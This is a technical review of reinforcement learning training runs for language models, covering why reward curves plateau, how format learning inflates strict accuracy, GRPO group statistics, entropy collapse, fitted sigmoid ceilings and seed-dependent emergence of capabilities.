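If nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap this large in either direction about 11% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain is −2 to 22 points. A test would need about 360 problems per checkpoint to detect a true gain of 10 points 80% of the time.

If both models answered the same 120 problems, comparing them problem by problem could be more decisive than comparing their totals. A net gain of 12 could come from 21 newly solved problems and 9 newly failed ones, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. It could also come from 36 newly solved and 24 newly failed, which would be unremarkable.

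Strict accuracy rose from 0.175 to 0.408, far too much to be chance (z is about 4), and the tag-rate rose even more. So the plateau in the trained score was false. The model probably also became better at mathematics, but that is much less certain, and these numbers are weak evidence that longer training adds reasoning.

The evidence that cosine decay caused the plateau is also incomplete. A 600-step run at a constant learning rate would test this directly. If that curve levelled off at the same place, the decay schedule would not be the cause.

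Another finding in the same paper suggests that the learning-rate schedule only partly explains the flattening. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable. They trained one autoencoder on all the checkpoints together, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout. About 86% of the total rise in the features' average activity had happened by step 50. If the cosine schedule spanned the 600 steps, the learning rate was then still at 98% of its peak, and the first 50 steps accounted for only a sixth of the learning rate summed over the run. Decay therefore cannot explain why the features slowed down so early, though it may have held back slower changes later on.

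### A score that measures the format of the answer

A better explanation for the early slowdown is that the model had nearly finished learning something easy, the answer format. The features that grew most respond to line breaks, arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas and the boundaries between solution steps. In two of the paper's examples, the original model reaches the correct answers, 7 and 70, but scores zero because it leaves out the required tag. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tag.

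A curve of strict accuracy can therefore climb because the model is learning to wrap its answers in the expected format, then slow down once it has mostly learned to do so. Any improvement in reasoning may continue too slowly to notice. A model trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, gained 0.23 in strict accuracy on that set but only 0.05 in lenient accuracy. On the harder MATH-500, the same model gained 0.13 in strict accuracy and 0.03 in lenient accuracy.

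Adding the amplified features directly to the original model's activity, with no reinforcement learning, raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192 and tag-rate from 0.092 to 0.600, about as high as in the trained model. This is good evidence that most of the first run's gain came from format.

An easy remedy is to plot lenient accuracy and tag-rate next to the reward to see which of them has stopped moving. Worked examples in the prompt give a second check, because they show the model what an answer should look like without training it. In another comparison in the paper, such examples raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, while the trained model scored 76.0% without them. On MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. So examples alone could produce nearly all of the gain on easy problems and about a third of it on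 harder ones.

Scoring can also hold a curve down when the model's attempts are cut off before they reach an answer. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) describes a model that made no progress on a simple number puzzle because a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) cut off every attempt. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. Logging the share of truncated attempts would reveal this problem at the first step.

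### Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed. If the chance of success on a problem is p, a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of success p | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% | almost never |
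| 25% | 10% | 90% | almost never |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 95% | almost never | 34% | 66% |
| 99% | almost never | 8% | 92% |

Learning thus slows at both ends of the scale. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general rule that when rewards are measured against the group's average, the size of the update is proportional to the spread of the rewards.

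Groups without a spread also weaken the gradient from the rest of the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the usual formula averages over all rollouts, including those that contribute nothing. If half contribute nothing, the average gradient is half as large, which with plain gradient steps has the same effect as halving the learning rate. In its experiment on text-based household tasks, about 40% of the batch contributed nothing. Stopping some unpromising groups early cut that to about 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times as large, close to the 1.2 expected when the contributing share rises from 60% to 72%.

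Logging two metrics reveals the problem of unanimous groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong. The first is the non-trivial ratio, which *LEEPS* (2026) defines as the share of groups with both right and wrong answers. The second is the share of problems on which every rollout fails, which *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracks. Subtracting both from one gives the share on which every rollout succeeds, which matters because all-right and all-wrong groups need different data. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that the share of unanimous groups tended to grow during training, as the model's behaviour became more predictable.

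A low share of mixed groups may accompany a plateau without causing it. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), average accuracy across three runs rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 steps and only to 25.4% in the next 150. The share of mixed groups, which provide the training signal, fell from 44.0% in the first 50 steps to 40.3% in the last 50. This small drop can hardly explain why progress slowed so much. The paper claims only that few mixed groups and an early plateau occurred together.

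The share of mixed groups was already low at the start, however. If the model had had a 25% chance of answering each item correctly, 90% of the groups would have been mixed. A share near 40% suggests that the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on many items, so it may have learned what it could from the rest. The measurements are also coarse. The test had 283 items, so the gain in the second half comes to about one item. The total gain ranged from 1.8 to 6.4 points depending on the seed.

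Verma describes a much more extreme case, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition problems. In about 70% of the steps, the reward and the loss were both exactly zero because every rollout had failed. The run looked like such a failure that Verma's side drafted an order to stop it. But the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning from those.

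Researchers can test whether a shortage of mixed groups is holding a score down by swapping in problems that the model solves some of the time. They can also keep drawing problems until the batch contains only mixed groups, which is called dynamic sampling. If the score starts rising again, the model had not reached its ceiling. Under dynamic sampling, the share of mixed groups is always 100%, so the useful figure to log is the number of discarded problems.

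### Loss of variety in the model's attempts

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely, which can make the model repeat itself. Researchers measure variety with entropy, which is −Σ p_i ln p_i for a choice among options with probabilities p_i. A choice between two equally likely next words has an entropy of 0.69. If one of the words has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06.

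Low entropy is harmless when the model has settled on a good method, but it becomes a problem when a better method is still rare. If the model tries the better method in 2% of its attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing it at least once. If lower entropy cuts that rate to 0.1%, the chance falls below 2%, and training has little opportunity to reinforce the method. The score then levels off at whatever the model's usual method can achieve.

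Entropy can collapse very early in training. Verma describes a run in which it collapsed at step 30, while the model was learning to use a search engine. A plot of entropy would show the collapse, and so would testing saved checkpoints with many attempts per problem. If pass@1 is flat while pass@64 falls, the model is losing alternative approaches.

To confirm that lost variety caused a plateau, researchers can restore the variety and keep training. They can raise the limit on how much a single update can increase a rare word's probability, which Verma recommends trying first when entropy falls. They can also sample more rollouts per problem, which helped the *BroRL* model improve again after a plateau, although that result alone doesn't show that lost variety was the cause.

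### Saturated or stalled?

Verma argues that most worries about a plateau are misplaced. On this view, a run that climbs and then levels off near a sensible accuracy has succeeded. The model has used up the available signal, so "pushing further mostly burns budget" and changing the settings at that point only adds noise.

The supporting example is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 81.7% at the start to 93.0% at step 50, 94.62% at step 100 and 94.85% at step 250. The gain over the last 150 steps was three problems out of 1,319, so stopping at step 100 would have made no measurable difference on this test.

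A test on which the model already scores 95% cannot show much further progress, whatever the model learns. The test may therefore be causing the plateau, and only harder problems would settle that. It is also easier to judge whether an accuracy is "sensible" on GSM8K, because everyone knows roughly what a good score is. On a harder or newer task, that judgment requires knowing the ceiling, which is the thing in question. The smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained might have seemed to level off at a sensible accuracy on AIME, yet it did better when trained by imitation.

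Verma also separates stalled runs, in which most groups are unanimous, from saturated runs, in which groups still vary while the average is near a ceiling. This test works for a model with a mid-range success rate, but at 95% success about two thirds of groups of eight will be entirely correct, so a saturated run on easy problems would count as stalled. Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately, as Verma advises elsewhere in the book, fixes this. A learning rate that has fallen to almost nothing can also flatten the curve while groups still vary, so variation alone doesn't show that a run has saturated.

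*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against stopping at the first plausible plateau. It trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion more tokens, much of it mathematics, code and science, and then applied reinforcement learning. After hundreds of steps, many of the benchmark curves were still rising or swinging around a rising average. The 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 kept improving on two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving on Codeforces and MATH-500.

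Runwal and colleagues also found that Granite's success rate rose steadily during reinforcement learning on programming problems it had failed in all 16 attempts beforehand. They take this as a sign that the model was learning new strategies, though, as with the hard tasks in *LegoEnv*, 16 failures are weak evidence that a problem was out of reach. The rising curve shows that learning was unfinished, whether or not the strategies were new.

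The same runs show that the distance between a model's current and starting weights can be a misleading measure of progress, because a model can apparently keep improving while that distance barely changes. Runwal and colleagues tracked the distance between steps 20 and 960. Most of the movement took place in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the distance levelled off, but many of the scores kept rising. The share of weights that had changed by more than 1% also kept growing, from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960.

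Much of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the problems were for the starting model. Verma's GSM8K run started from a model that already solved four fifths of the test. Runwal and colleagues chose mathematics problems that Granite had solved exactly once in 16 attempts, which left much room for improvement. When they applied reinforcement learning to base models without the extra training stage, most stayed near zero on AIME throughout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that gains depended on the starting model. Models already tuned for mathematics gained little lenient accuracy, while an untuned one gained 0.10 to 0.15.

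Verma's rule is therefore a sensible way to save money on an easy task with a nearly perfect score, but a flat curve is much weaker evidence of a ceiling on a hard task. Researchers cannot identify real saturation from a single log. Their case for it gets stronger as they rule out the other causes, and the most direct evidence is a continued run that changes the suspected cause and still gains nothing. Even this test can fail, since Verma warns that a constant learning rate can set off a late collapse in longer runs, and a restarted run that collapses does not show where the ceiling was.

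### Statistical tests for when to stop

Judging by eye whether a curve has gone flat is unreliable, and several researchers have tried to replace it with a formal test. *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test based on slope. It fits a straight line, c₀ + c₁k, to the recent training losses, where k is the step. The null hypothesis is that the loss is no longer falling (c₁ ≥ 0). If the test rejects this with high confidence, the learning rate stays the same. Otherwise, the method lowers it.

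In image classification experiments, after the first reduction, this test kept lowering the learning rate too soon, which hurt the final results. The underlying problem is that a real slope can be too small to detect. Suppose a researcher applies the same test to ten accuracy scores taken 50 steps apart, each with random noise of 2 points. The fitted slope must exceed about 0.8 points per 100 steps to count as a rise at the usual 5% level. A model that is truly gaining 0.4 points per 100 steps will fail the test about four times out of five, even though it would gain 8 points over another 2,000 steps at that pace.

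(In GRPO, the training loss is a particularly poor thing to test. In Verma's 32-billion-parameter run, it was exactly zero whenever every rollout failed.)

Terry and colleagues also looked at the shape of the fluctuations. They reasoned that once learning stops, only noise remains, so recent accuracy values should follow a normal distribution and the changes between them should average zero. They slid a window along the accuracy curve, tested each position for both properties, and stopped training when enough recent windows passed both tests. Across ten kinds of image classifier, they reported accuracy comparable to the best of the usual stopping rules with at most 77% of the training passes.

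They then added a disclaimer to the front of the paper saying that the method is not valid. A test can reject normality or a zero mean, but failing to reject either doesn't establish that it holds. They also concede that they tuned one setting to each dataset using knowledge that would not be available in practice.

Larger samples and less noise would make both tests better at detecting a slow rise, but would not help with an intermediate plateau. If two runs have the same scores up to step 500, and then one stays flat forever while the other climbs, any test that uses only the scores up to step 500 must give the same result for both. A test that correctly stops the first run would therefore also stop the second, which was going to improve. The model in DELTA would have passed a test for flatness at almost any point during the 450 steps before its jump.

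Information from outside the observation window can distinguish the two runs. This can be an assumption about the shape of the whole curve, as in fitted ceilings, or a change to the training itself. Zhang and colleagues take the second approach. When their tests suggest that progress has stopped, their method lowers the learning rate and continues training, so a plateau caused by too high a rate can still end.

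## Can the early part of a run predict where it will level off?

If training runs of a certain kind all follow the same type of curve, researchers can fit that curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, including the level where it flattens out.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (October 2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed such a curve for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems:

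R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the computing time spent so far, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the average share of correct attempts on problems kept out of training.
- R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning starts.
- A is the ceiling.
- C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

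This is a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of C, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point, 40%, after 1,000 GPU-hours. After 3,000 hours it will be at 50% if B is 1 and at 56% if B is 2.

The formula also gives the length of run needed to get close to the ceiling. A model has made a share f of its total gain when

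C = C_mid × (f / (1 − f))^(1/B).

For 95% of the gain, f/(1 − f) is 19, so the run must last C_mid × 19^(1/B).

| Share of the total gain | B = 1 | B = 1.7 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × C_mid | 1 × C_mid | 1 × C_mid |
| 90% | 9 × C_mid | 3.6 × C_mid | 3 × C_mid |
| 95% | 19 × C_mid | 5.7 × C_mid | 4.4 × C_mid |
| 99% | 99 × C_mid | 15 × C_mid | 10 × C_mid |

Skills trained in the same run can level off at very different times, and the exponent can matter more than the halfway point in determining when. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together and fitted a curve to each score. Programming reached its halfway point first, at about 1,700 GPU-hours compared with 2,900 for mathematics. But its exponent was only 1.09, compared with 2.05 for mathematics, so by the formula programming needs about 25,000 GPU-hours to make 95% of its gain, while mathematics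 needs about 12,000.

### Fitting half of a very long run

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. This run took 100,000 of the more than 400,000 GPU-hours used in their study. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Their training recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques that had held up well in their shorter experiments. Its learning rate stays constant after a brief warm-up, so the first half of a long run is the same as a run half as long.

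A sigmoid fitted to the scores up to 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The scores from the second half of the run stayed close to the predicted curve and levelled off near 0.65.

They also tried a power law, the usual choice for the text-prediction stage of training:

R(C) = A − D/C^B,

where D is a constant. Fitted to the same data, it put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. When they dropped the scores from before 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. (Their search for the best sigmoid only covered ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80, so it could never have returned 1.0, but 0.645 lies well inside that range.)

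The power law fails because of its shape. Plotted against the logarithm of computing time, the sigmoid steepens until C_mid, about 10,900 hours in this run, and then flattens, whereas a power law flattens from the start. Fitting a power law to scores that are still steepening makes it flatten as little as possible, which pushes up the ceiling it predicts. Far beyond C_mid the two formulas are nearly the same, and the power law did give the right ceiling when Khatri and colleagues fitted it only to the scores between 30,000 and 60,000 hours, though by then there was little left to predict.

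That last point applies to the sigmoid too. With the published values (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the curve reaches 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. It predicts that the second half of the run would add less than 5% of the total gain, which is at most 3 percentage points. A forecast that the score would stay at its 50,000-hour level would have been nearly right.

The other successful forecasts look similar. Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 8,000 hours of their standard 16,000-hour runs, and the model had made about 90% of its gain by then. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000, nearly three times as far. That model had also made about 90% of its gain by the end of the fitted part.

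There is strong evidence that a sigmoid can locate a run's ceiling once the curve has clearly begun to bend towards it, and that a run with a good recipe then continues as predicted. These runs did not test whether a sigmoid can forecast the ceiling from the first third of the climb, which would be much harder.

### Why the first stretch is left out

Khatri and colleagues normally exclude about the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits. During the first pass over the training problems, the reward rises quickly and almost in a straight line before following the sigmoid. With less stable recipes, the reward also tends to flatten too soon or fluctuate early on. Including this stretch in a fit can place the estimated ceiling at a temporary plateau.

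The cut-off for excluding early scores from the fit was chosen by trial. A later cut-off left too few points to fit, and an earlier one included too much noise. In the 100,000-hour run, excluding the early scores made little difference, since the estimated ceiling was 0.645 with or without them.

In most of their runs, 1,500 GPU-hours corresponded to about 1,000 steps of 768 rollouts each. Dang and Ngo's run had only 500 steps of about 75 rollouts each. By this standard, it ended too early to predict where it would level off, as did many of the runs behind claims about plateaus.

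### Early leaders and late winners

In the formula, the ceiling A is separate from C_mid and B, which describe speed. An early comparison mostly measures speed, so the recipe that is ahead at that point may still have the lower ceiling.

Allowing the ScaleRL model longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its fitted ceiling. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer, the ceiling was 0.610 and the model reached half its total gain after about 2,500 hours. With a limit of 32,000, the ceiling was 0.645, but reaching half the gain took about 11,300 hours. At 8,000 hours, the fitted curves put the first run at 90% of its total gain and the second at 34%. A researcher who compared them then would have dropped the run with longer answers, although it later overtook the other. Larger batches also started behind smaller ones and finished higher.

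The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model, and even a technical detail can change it. During training, the processors that generate rollouts run different software from those that update the weights. The two therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer with more precise 32-bit numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this change, they could have reported in good faith that reinforcement learning takes this model to 52%.

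Three repeat runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below about 0.02 as noise. The 0.09 gap between the two precision figures is far above that margin. But the margin comes from stable 16,000-hour runs, while both precision figures come from runs of a few thousand hours, where the fit is probably less certain.

The precision setting also mattered much less in the finished recipe, ScaleRL, where removing it alone changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. Perhaps the other components had already made training less sensitive to numerical errors. Whatever the reason, better precision does not raise the ceiling by a fixed number of points.

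*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the same sigmoid for a system that generates its own practice problems. The fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the last 10% to 30% of the data, or a random half of it, was left out. The curve was fitted to the share of training problems solved at least once so far, which can never fall and is therefore smoother than ordinary accuracy. The paper still treats the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement, because the true ceiling cannot be observed. A stable fit suggests that noise in the data has little effect on the estimate, but it does not show that a sigmoid is the right shape.

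### When the window ends before the bend

Most researchers cannot afford runs that reach the flat part of the sigmoid. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested what happens when the fit has to stop earlier. At Berkeley, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two ways, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. To the scores from the first 200 steps, they fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve,

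R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref),

where b is the slope and C_ref is the point at which the line passes through the starting score. With this curve, every doubling of computing time adds the same number of points, forever.

The two curves fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so those steps gave no good reason to prefer either one. For scores averaged across benchmarks, each curve had an R² above 0.99, which means that it accounted for more than 99% of the variation. On single benchmarks, R² was lower, mostly between 0.85 and 0.99, but still similar for the two curves.

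Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computing time. The mathematics run kept rising and stayed closer to the log-linear curve than to the sigmoid. The mixed run levelled off, and the sigmoid was closer on the average score and on three of the tests, including AIME and MATH-500. Only one of the two runs had been near a plateau, although both used the same model, algorithm and window.

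The published coefficients show how suddenly the forecasts separate. These are the two predictions for the mixed run on AIME 2024, where the model started at 14.3%:

| Step | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 28% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |
| 200 (end of the fit) | 45% | 47% |
| 350 | 46% | 55% |
| 1,000 (never run) | 46% | 69% |

The measured score at step 200 was 46.2%, halfway between the two. Each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the difference was less than one problem at step 200 and nearly three problems by step 350.

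A little algebra explains the resemblance. If f is the share of the gain made so far, the slope of the sigmoid against ln C is

(A − R₀) × B × f × (1 − f).

Between 30% and 70% of the gain, f(1 − f) stays between 0.21 and 0.25, so the slope hardly changes and the curve looks like a straight line. Cheng and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model of how training shifts a language model between reasoning strategies. Both formulas approximate progress in this simplified model, with an error that shrinks as the square of the window's width. Either formula should therefore fit well over a narrow window, and a good fit there is little evidence of where the ceiling is.

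Some of the fitted ceilings were meaningless. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the fit gave a ceiling of 100%, the highest value allowed, and a halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours. The model's score had risen from 29% to 35% in 200 steps. For the mixed run on the same test, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% with training measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with it measured in steps. The score at step 200 was 36.7%, so the model was less than halfway through its gain by the first estimate and almost finished by the second. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

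The problem gets worse the earlier the window ends. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B.

The data then determine (A − R₀)/C_mid^B but not the ceiling A, because a higher ceiling with a later halfway point gives almost the same early curve. For example, when B = 1, a run that gains 30 points in total and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 hours initially improves by about 0.03 points per hour, as does a run that gains 60 points and reaches its halfway point at 2,000 hours.

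| GPU-hours | Gain so far, if the total is 30 points | Gain so far, if the total is 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 50 |

Two runs whose ceilings are 30 points apart differ by half a point after 200 hours. In DELTA, a ceiling of 100% would have fitted the flat part before the late jump about as well as a ceiling of 1%.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied small language models that learn chess from records of human games and then practise on puzzles with reinforcement learning. They ran 36 combinations of model size and amount of earlier training, each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Most of the runs ended before performance levelled off, so the ceiling was poorly determined. Only the smallest models in the comparison, with 20 million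 parameters, came close enough to a ceiling for one to be fitted. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. Even 5,000 steps can therefore be too few to estimate the ceiling if the model is large for its task.

Shen and colleagues therefore stopped estimating ceilings for most runs and fitted the log-linear curve instead. They treat its slope as describing only the observed range, because the same run would give a smaller slope if observed very early or close to saturation. This is a sensible way to handle an unfinished run, since the data can strongly support a statement such as "each tenfold increase in computing time added four points over this range" even when they can't be used to predict where the run will level off.

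They also found that, across the 36 runs, a model's error in predicting human moves before reinforcement learning strongly predicted its puzzle score afterwards, and was more informative than the run's own first steps. Using that error and the amount of earlier training, they predicted the whole curve of a run left out of the fit, and were typically off by 1 percentage point. When they left out every run of the largest model, they were typically off by almost 5 points. This method needs a set of comparable runs, which a laboratory may have but a single study usually does not.

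### Forecasts for ordinary runs

ScaleRL is a carefully stabilised recipe, and its designers measured progress on a large held-out test. Zhao, Li and colleagues (November 2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tried forecasting under less favourable conditions. They collected 682 real training runs, including 150 reinforcement learning runs from more than twenty public projects. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and had to predict the rest. They scored it by

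skill = 1 − (its error / the error of repeating the last observed value),

averaged over runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and assuming that nothing will change scores 0.

The best curve-fitting method scored 0.66 on the smooth error curves of the text-prediction stage but only 0.13 on the curves from reinforcement learning, where it was slightly better than assuming no change. The best forecaster overall was Claude Opus 5, a general language model that was also given the run's settings, description and code. It scored 0.43, or 0.33 without the description and code.

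This does not contradict Khatri and colleagues, since a fifth of a run is much less than half, many of these projects logged a noisy training reward, and the recipes were whatever people happened to use. But it is a better guide to what a reader can expect from the early part of an ordinary run. It also weakens the case for choosing between recipes early. When Zhao and colleagues used forecasts to decide which reinforcement learning runs to continue, they did no better than by keeping whichever runs were currently ahead. As the example of answer length shows, that rule can pick the wrong run.

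Forecasts of failure were poor as well. With a positive B and a ceiling above the starting score, the sigmoid can only rise, so it cannot represent a decline. Khatri and colleagues' own starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe did so after about 6,000. The close agreement between forecast and result holds for recipes that stayed stable, and only a long run can show which ones do. They found one useful warning sign outside the score, which was the share of answers that hit the length limit. Training usually broke down when that share was 10% to 15%. Zhao and colleagues' collection included 100 failed runs, and almost every monitor missed more than half of the failures when it was allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

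### Other scores and other things to extrapolate

Extrapolation may be difficult partly because of how performance is scored. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average number of points per game was hard to extrapolate, because points do not track learning evenly. They then compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted which agent scored higher on each level, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing time. A line fitted to small computing budgets predicted win rates with an error of about 6 percentage points at 10 times the largest of those budgets, and about 11 percentage points at 100 times.

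The hundredfold forecast is not comparable to the twofold ones above, because it predicts how good a larger run will be if someone plans it well, not where a given run will level off. Each point on the line is a separate agent, trained to the end of its own budget with a model size and settings chosen for that budget. An Elo rating is also only relative to the other agents, so a developer cannot use it to work out what share of problems a model will solve.

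*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the score aside and extrapolates the model's outputs. A language model gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, which determines that token's probability. The paper takes the logits l₀ and l₁ from checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁ and continues the change in a straight line to a later step t:

l = l₀ + α(l₁ − l₀), with α = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

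On AIME 2024, the extrapolated model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.9% for the model that was actually trained, and it also scored higher on three other tests. The paper presents this as confirmation that the outputs are predictable. Extrapolation is useful here for getting a better model with little compute, but as a forecast of what more training would do, it overestimated the AIME score by 2.7 points.

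### How far a forecast reaches

Forecasts of a single run's score on problems like those it trains on have succeeded up to about twice the computing time used to fit them, and nearly three times in the case of Scout. Forecasts are less reliable outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues found that predictions held up well on mathematics tests but less well on programming and planning, where scores changed less smoothly. Khatri and colleagues saw small-batch runs stagnate on outside benchmarks while the score on held-out training problems was still improving, so a forecast that is correct for one test can be wrong for another.

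The most basic limit on these predictions is that they assume performance rises only once. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues watched agents learn to fight enemies and then, with more training, stop fighting and find the way into a dungeon instead, which earned more. Around this switch, the smooth trend broke down, and a smaller model temporarily did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers all of reinforcement learning.

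A made-up example shows how an early fit can completely miss a second rise. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has two skills to learn. The first adds 20 points, with C_mid = 500 hours and B = 2. The second adds 30 points, with C_mid = 20,000 hours and B = 3. A researcher fits a sigmoid to the first 2,000 hours, finds a ceiling of about 40%, and predicts 39.7% at 4,000 hours. The researcher then trains to 4,000 hours as a check and measures 39.9%. The forecast has passed the same test that ScaleRL passed, at twice the fitted computing time, but the model would score 67% at 40,000 hours because of the second skill.

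## What do runs without the capability prove about longer runs?

When a run ends with the score still near zero, researchers have no rise from which to extrapolate a curve, but they can repeat the run with new seeds and count how often the capability appears. If it never appears, they can use the number of runs to put an upper bound on the probability of it appearing within the steps observed. Conclusions about longer training require further assumptions, which affect those conclusions more than the count does.

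### The same settings can succeed or fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump if, by chance, the run at one size failed and the run at the next succeeded.

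The same split appeared in the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A researcher who tried three seeds at 10% could have seen all three fail, even though other runs learned the skill from the same data.

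Most fine-tuning runs probably vary less than this, since they start from identical weights and differ only in the order of the problems and the sampling of answers. The budget was also fixed, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, report a case where the length of the run clearly mattered. They trained a small network on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, and counted the task as learned once accuracy on unseen sums reached 95%. At a learning rate of 0.001, one of five seeds reached that threshold within 100,000 steps, at step 94,500. If the runs had stopped at 94,000 steps, none would have counted as successes. The five runs finished at 93.7% on average, so the four that missed the threshold had learned most of the task and would have passed a slightly lower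 one. At three times the learning rate, all five seeds succeeded, after about 27,500 steps.

A few seeds can easily miss a capability. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a network of about 12,000 parameters on an arithmetic task and got 0 successes from 3 seeds, then 3 from 10. If each seed has a 30% chance of success, three seeds will all fail 34% of the time.

In another experiment, Ootani kept the same seeds and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. This changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the number of successes only rose from 74 to 81. The outcome of a single seed can therefore depend on rounding errors, and the share of successful seeds is much easier to reproduce.

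Successful runs also differ in how long they take. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained small transformers to look up a code using a short selector. The models ignored the selector at first, then began to use it after about 1,600 steps with 10,000 training examples and after about 3,950 with 20,000. In repeats with three seeds, the standard deviation of the number of steps before this change was between 22% and 71% of the mean.

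Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers to report the latest value assigned to an item in a document. When the outdated value appeared three times, the models needed between 1,900 and 9,600 steps to learn the task, across five versions of the data and three seeds. On one version, two seeds took 3,400 and 9,600 steps, so a 5,000-step study of that version could have found either that the model learned the task or that it did not, depending on the seed.

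### Emergence time as survival data

Runs that end without the capability are censored, and medical statisticians' methods for censored data carry over directly, with "survival" meaning that the capability is still absent. The survival curve S(t) is the share of runs in which the capability has not appeared by step t. The hazard h(t) is the chance that it appears at step t, given that it has not appeared before. The two are related by

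S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The standard way to estimate the curve comes from a 1958 paper by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. When m runs are still going without the capability and it appears in d of them, their method multiplies the curve's current value by 1 − d/m.

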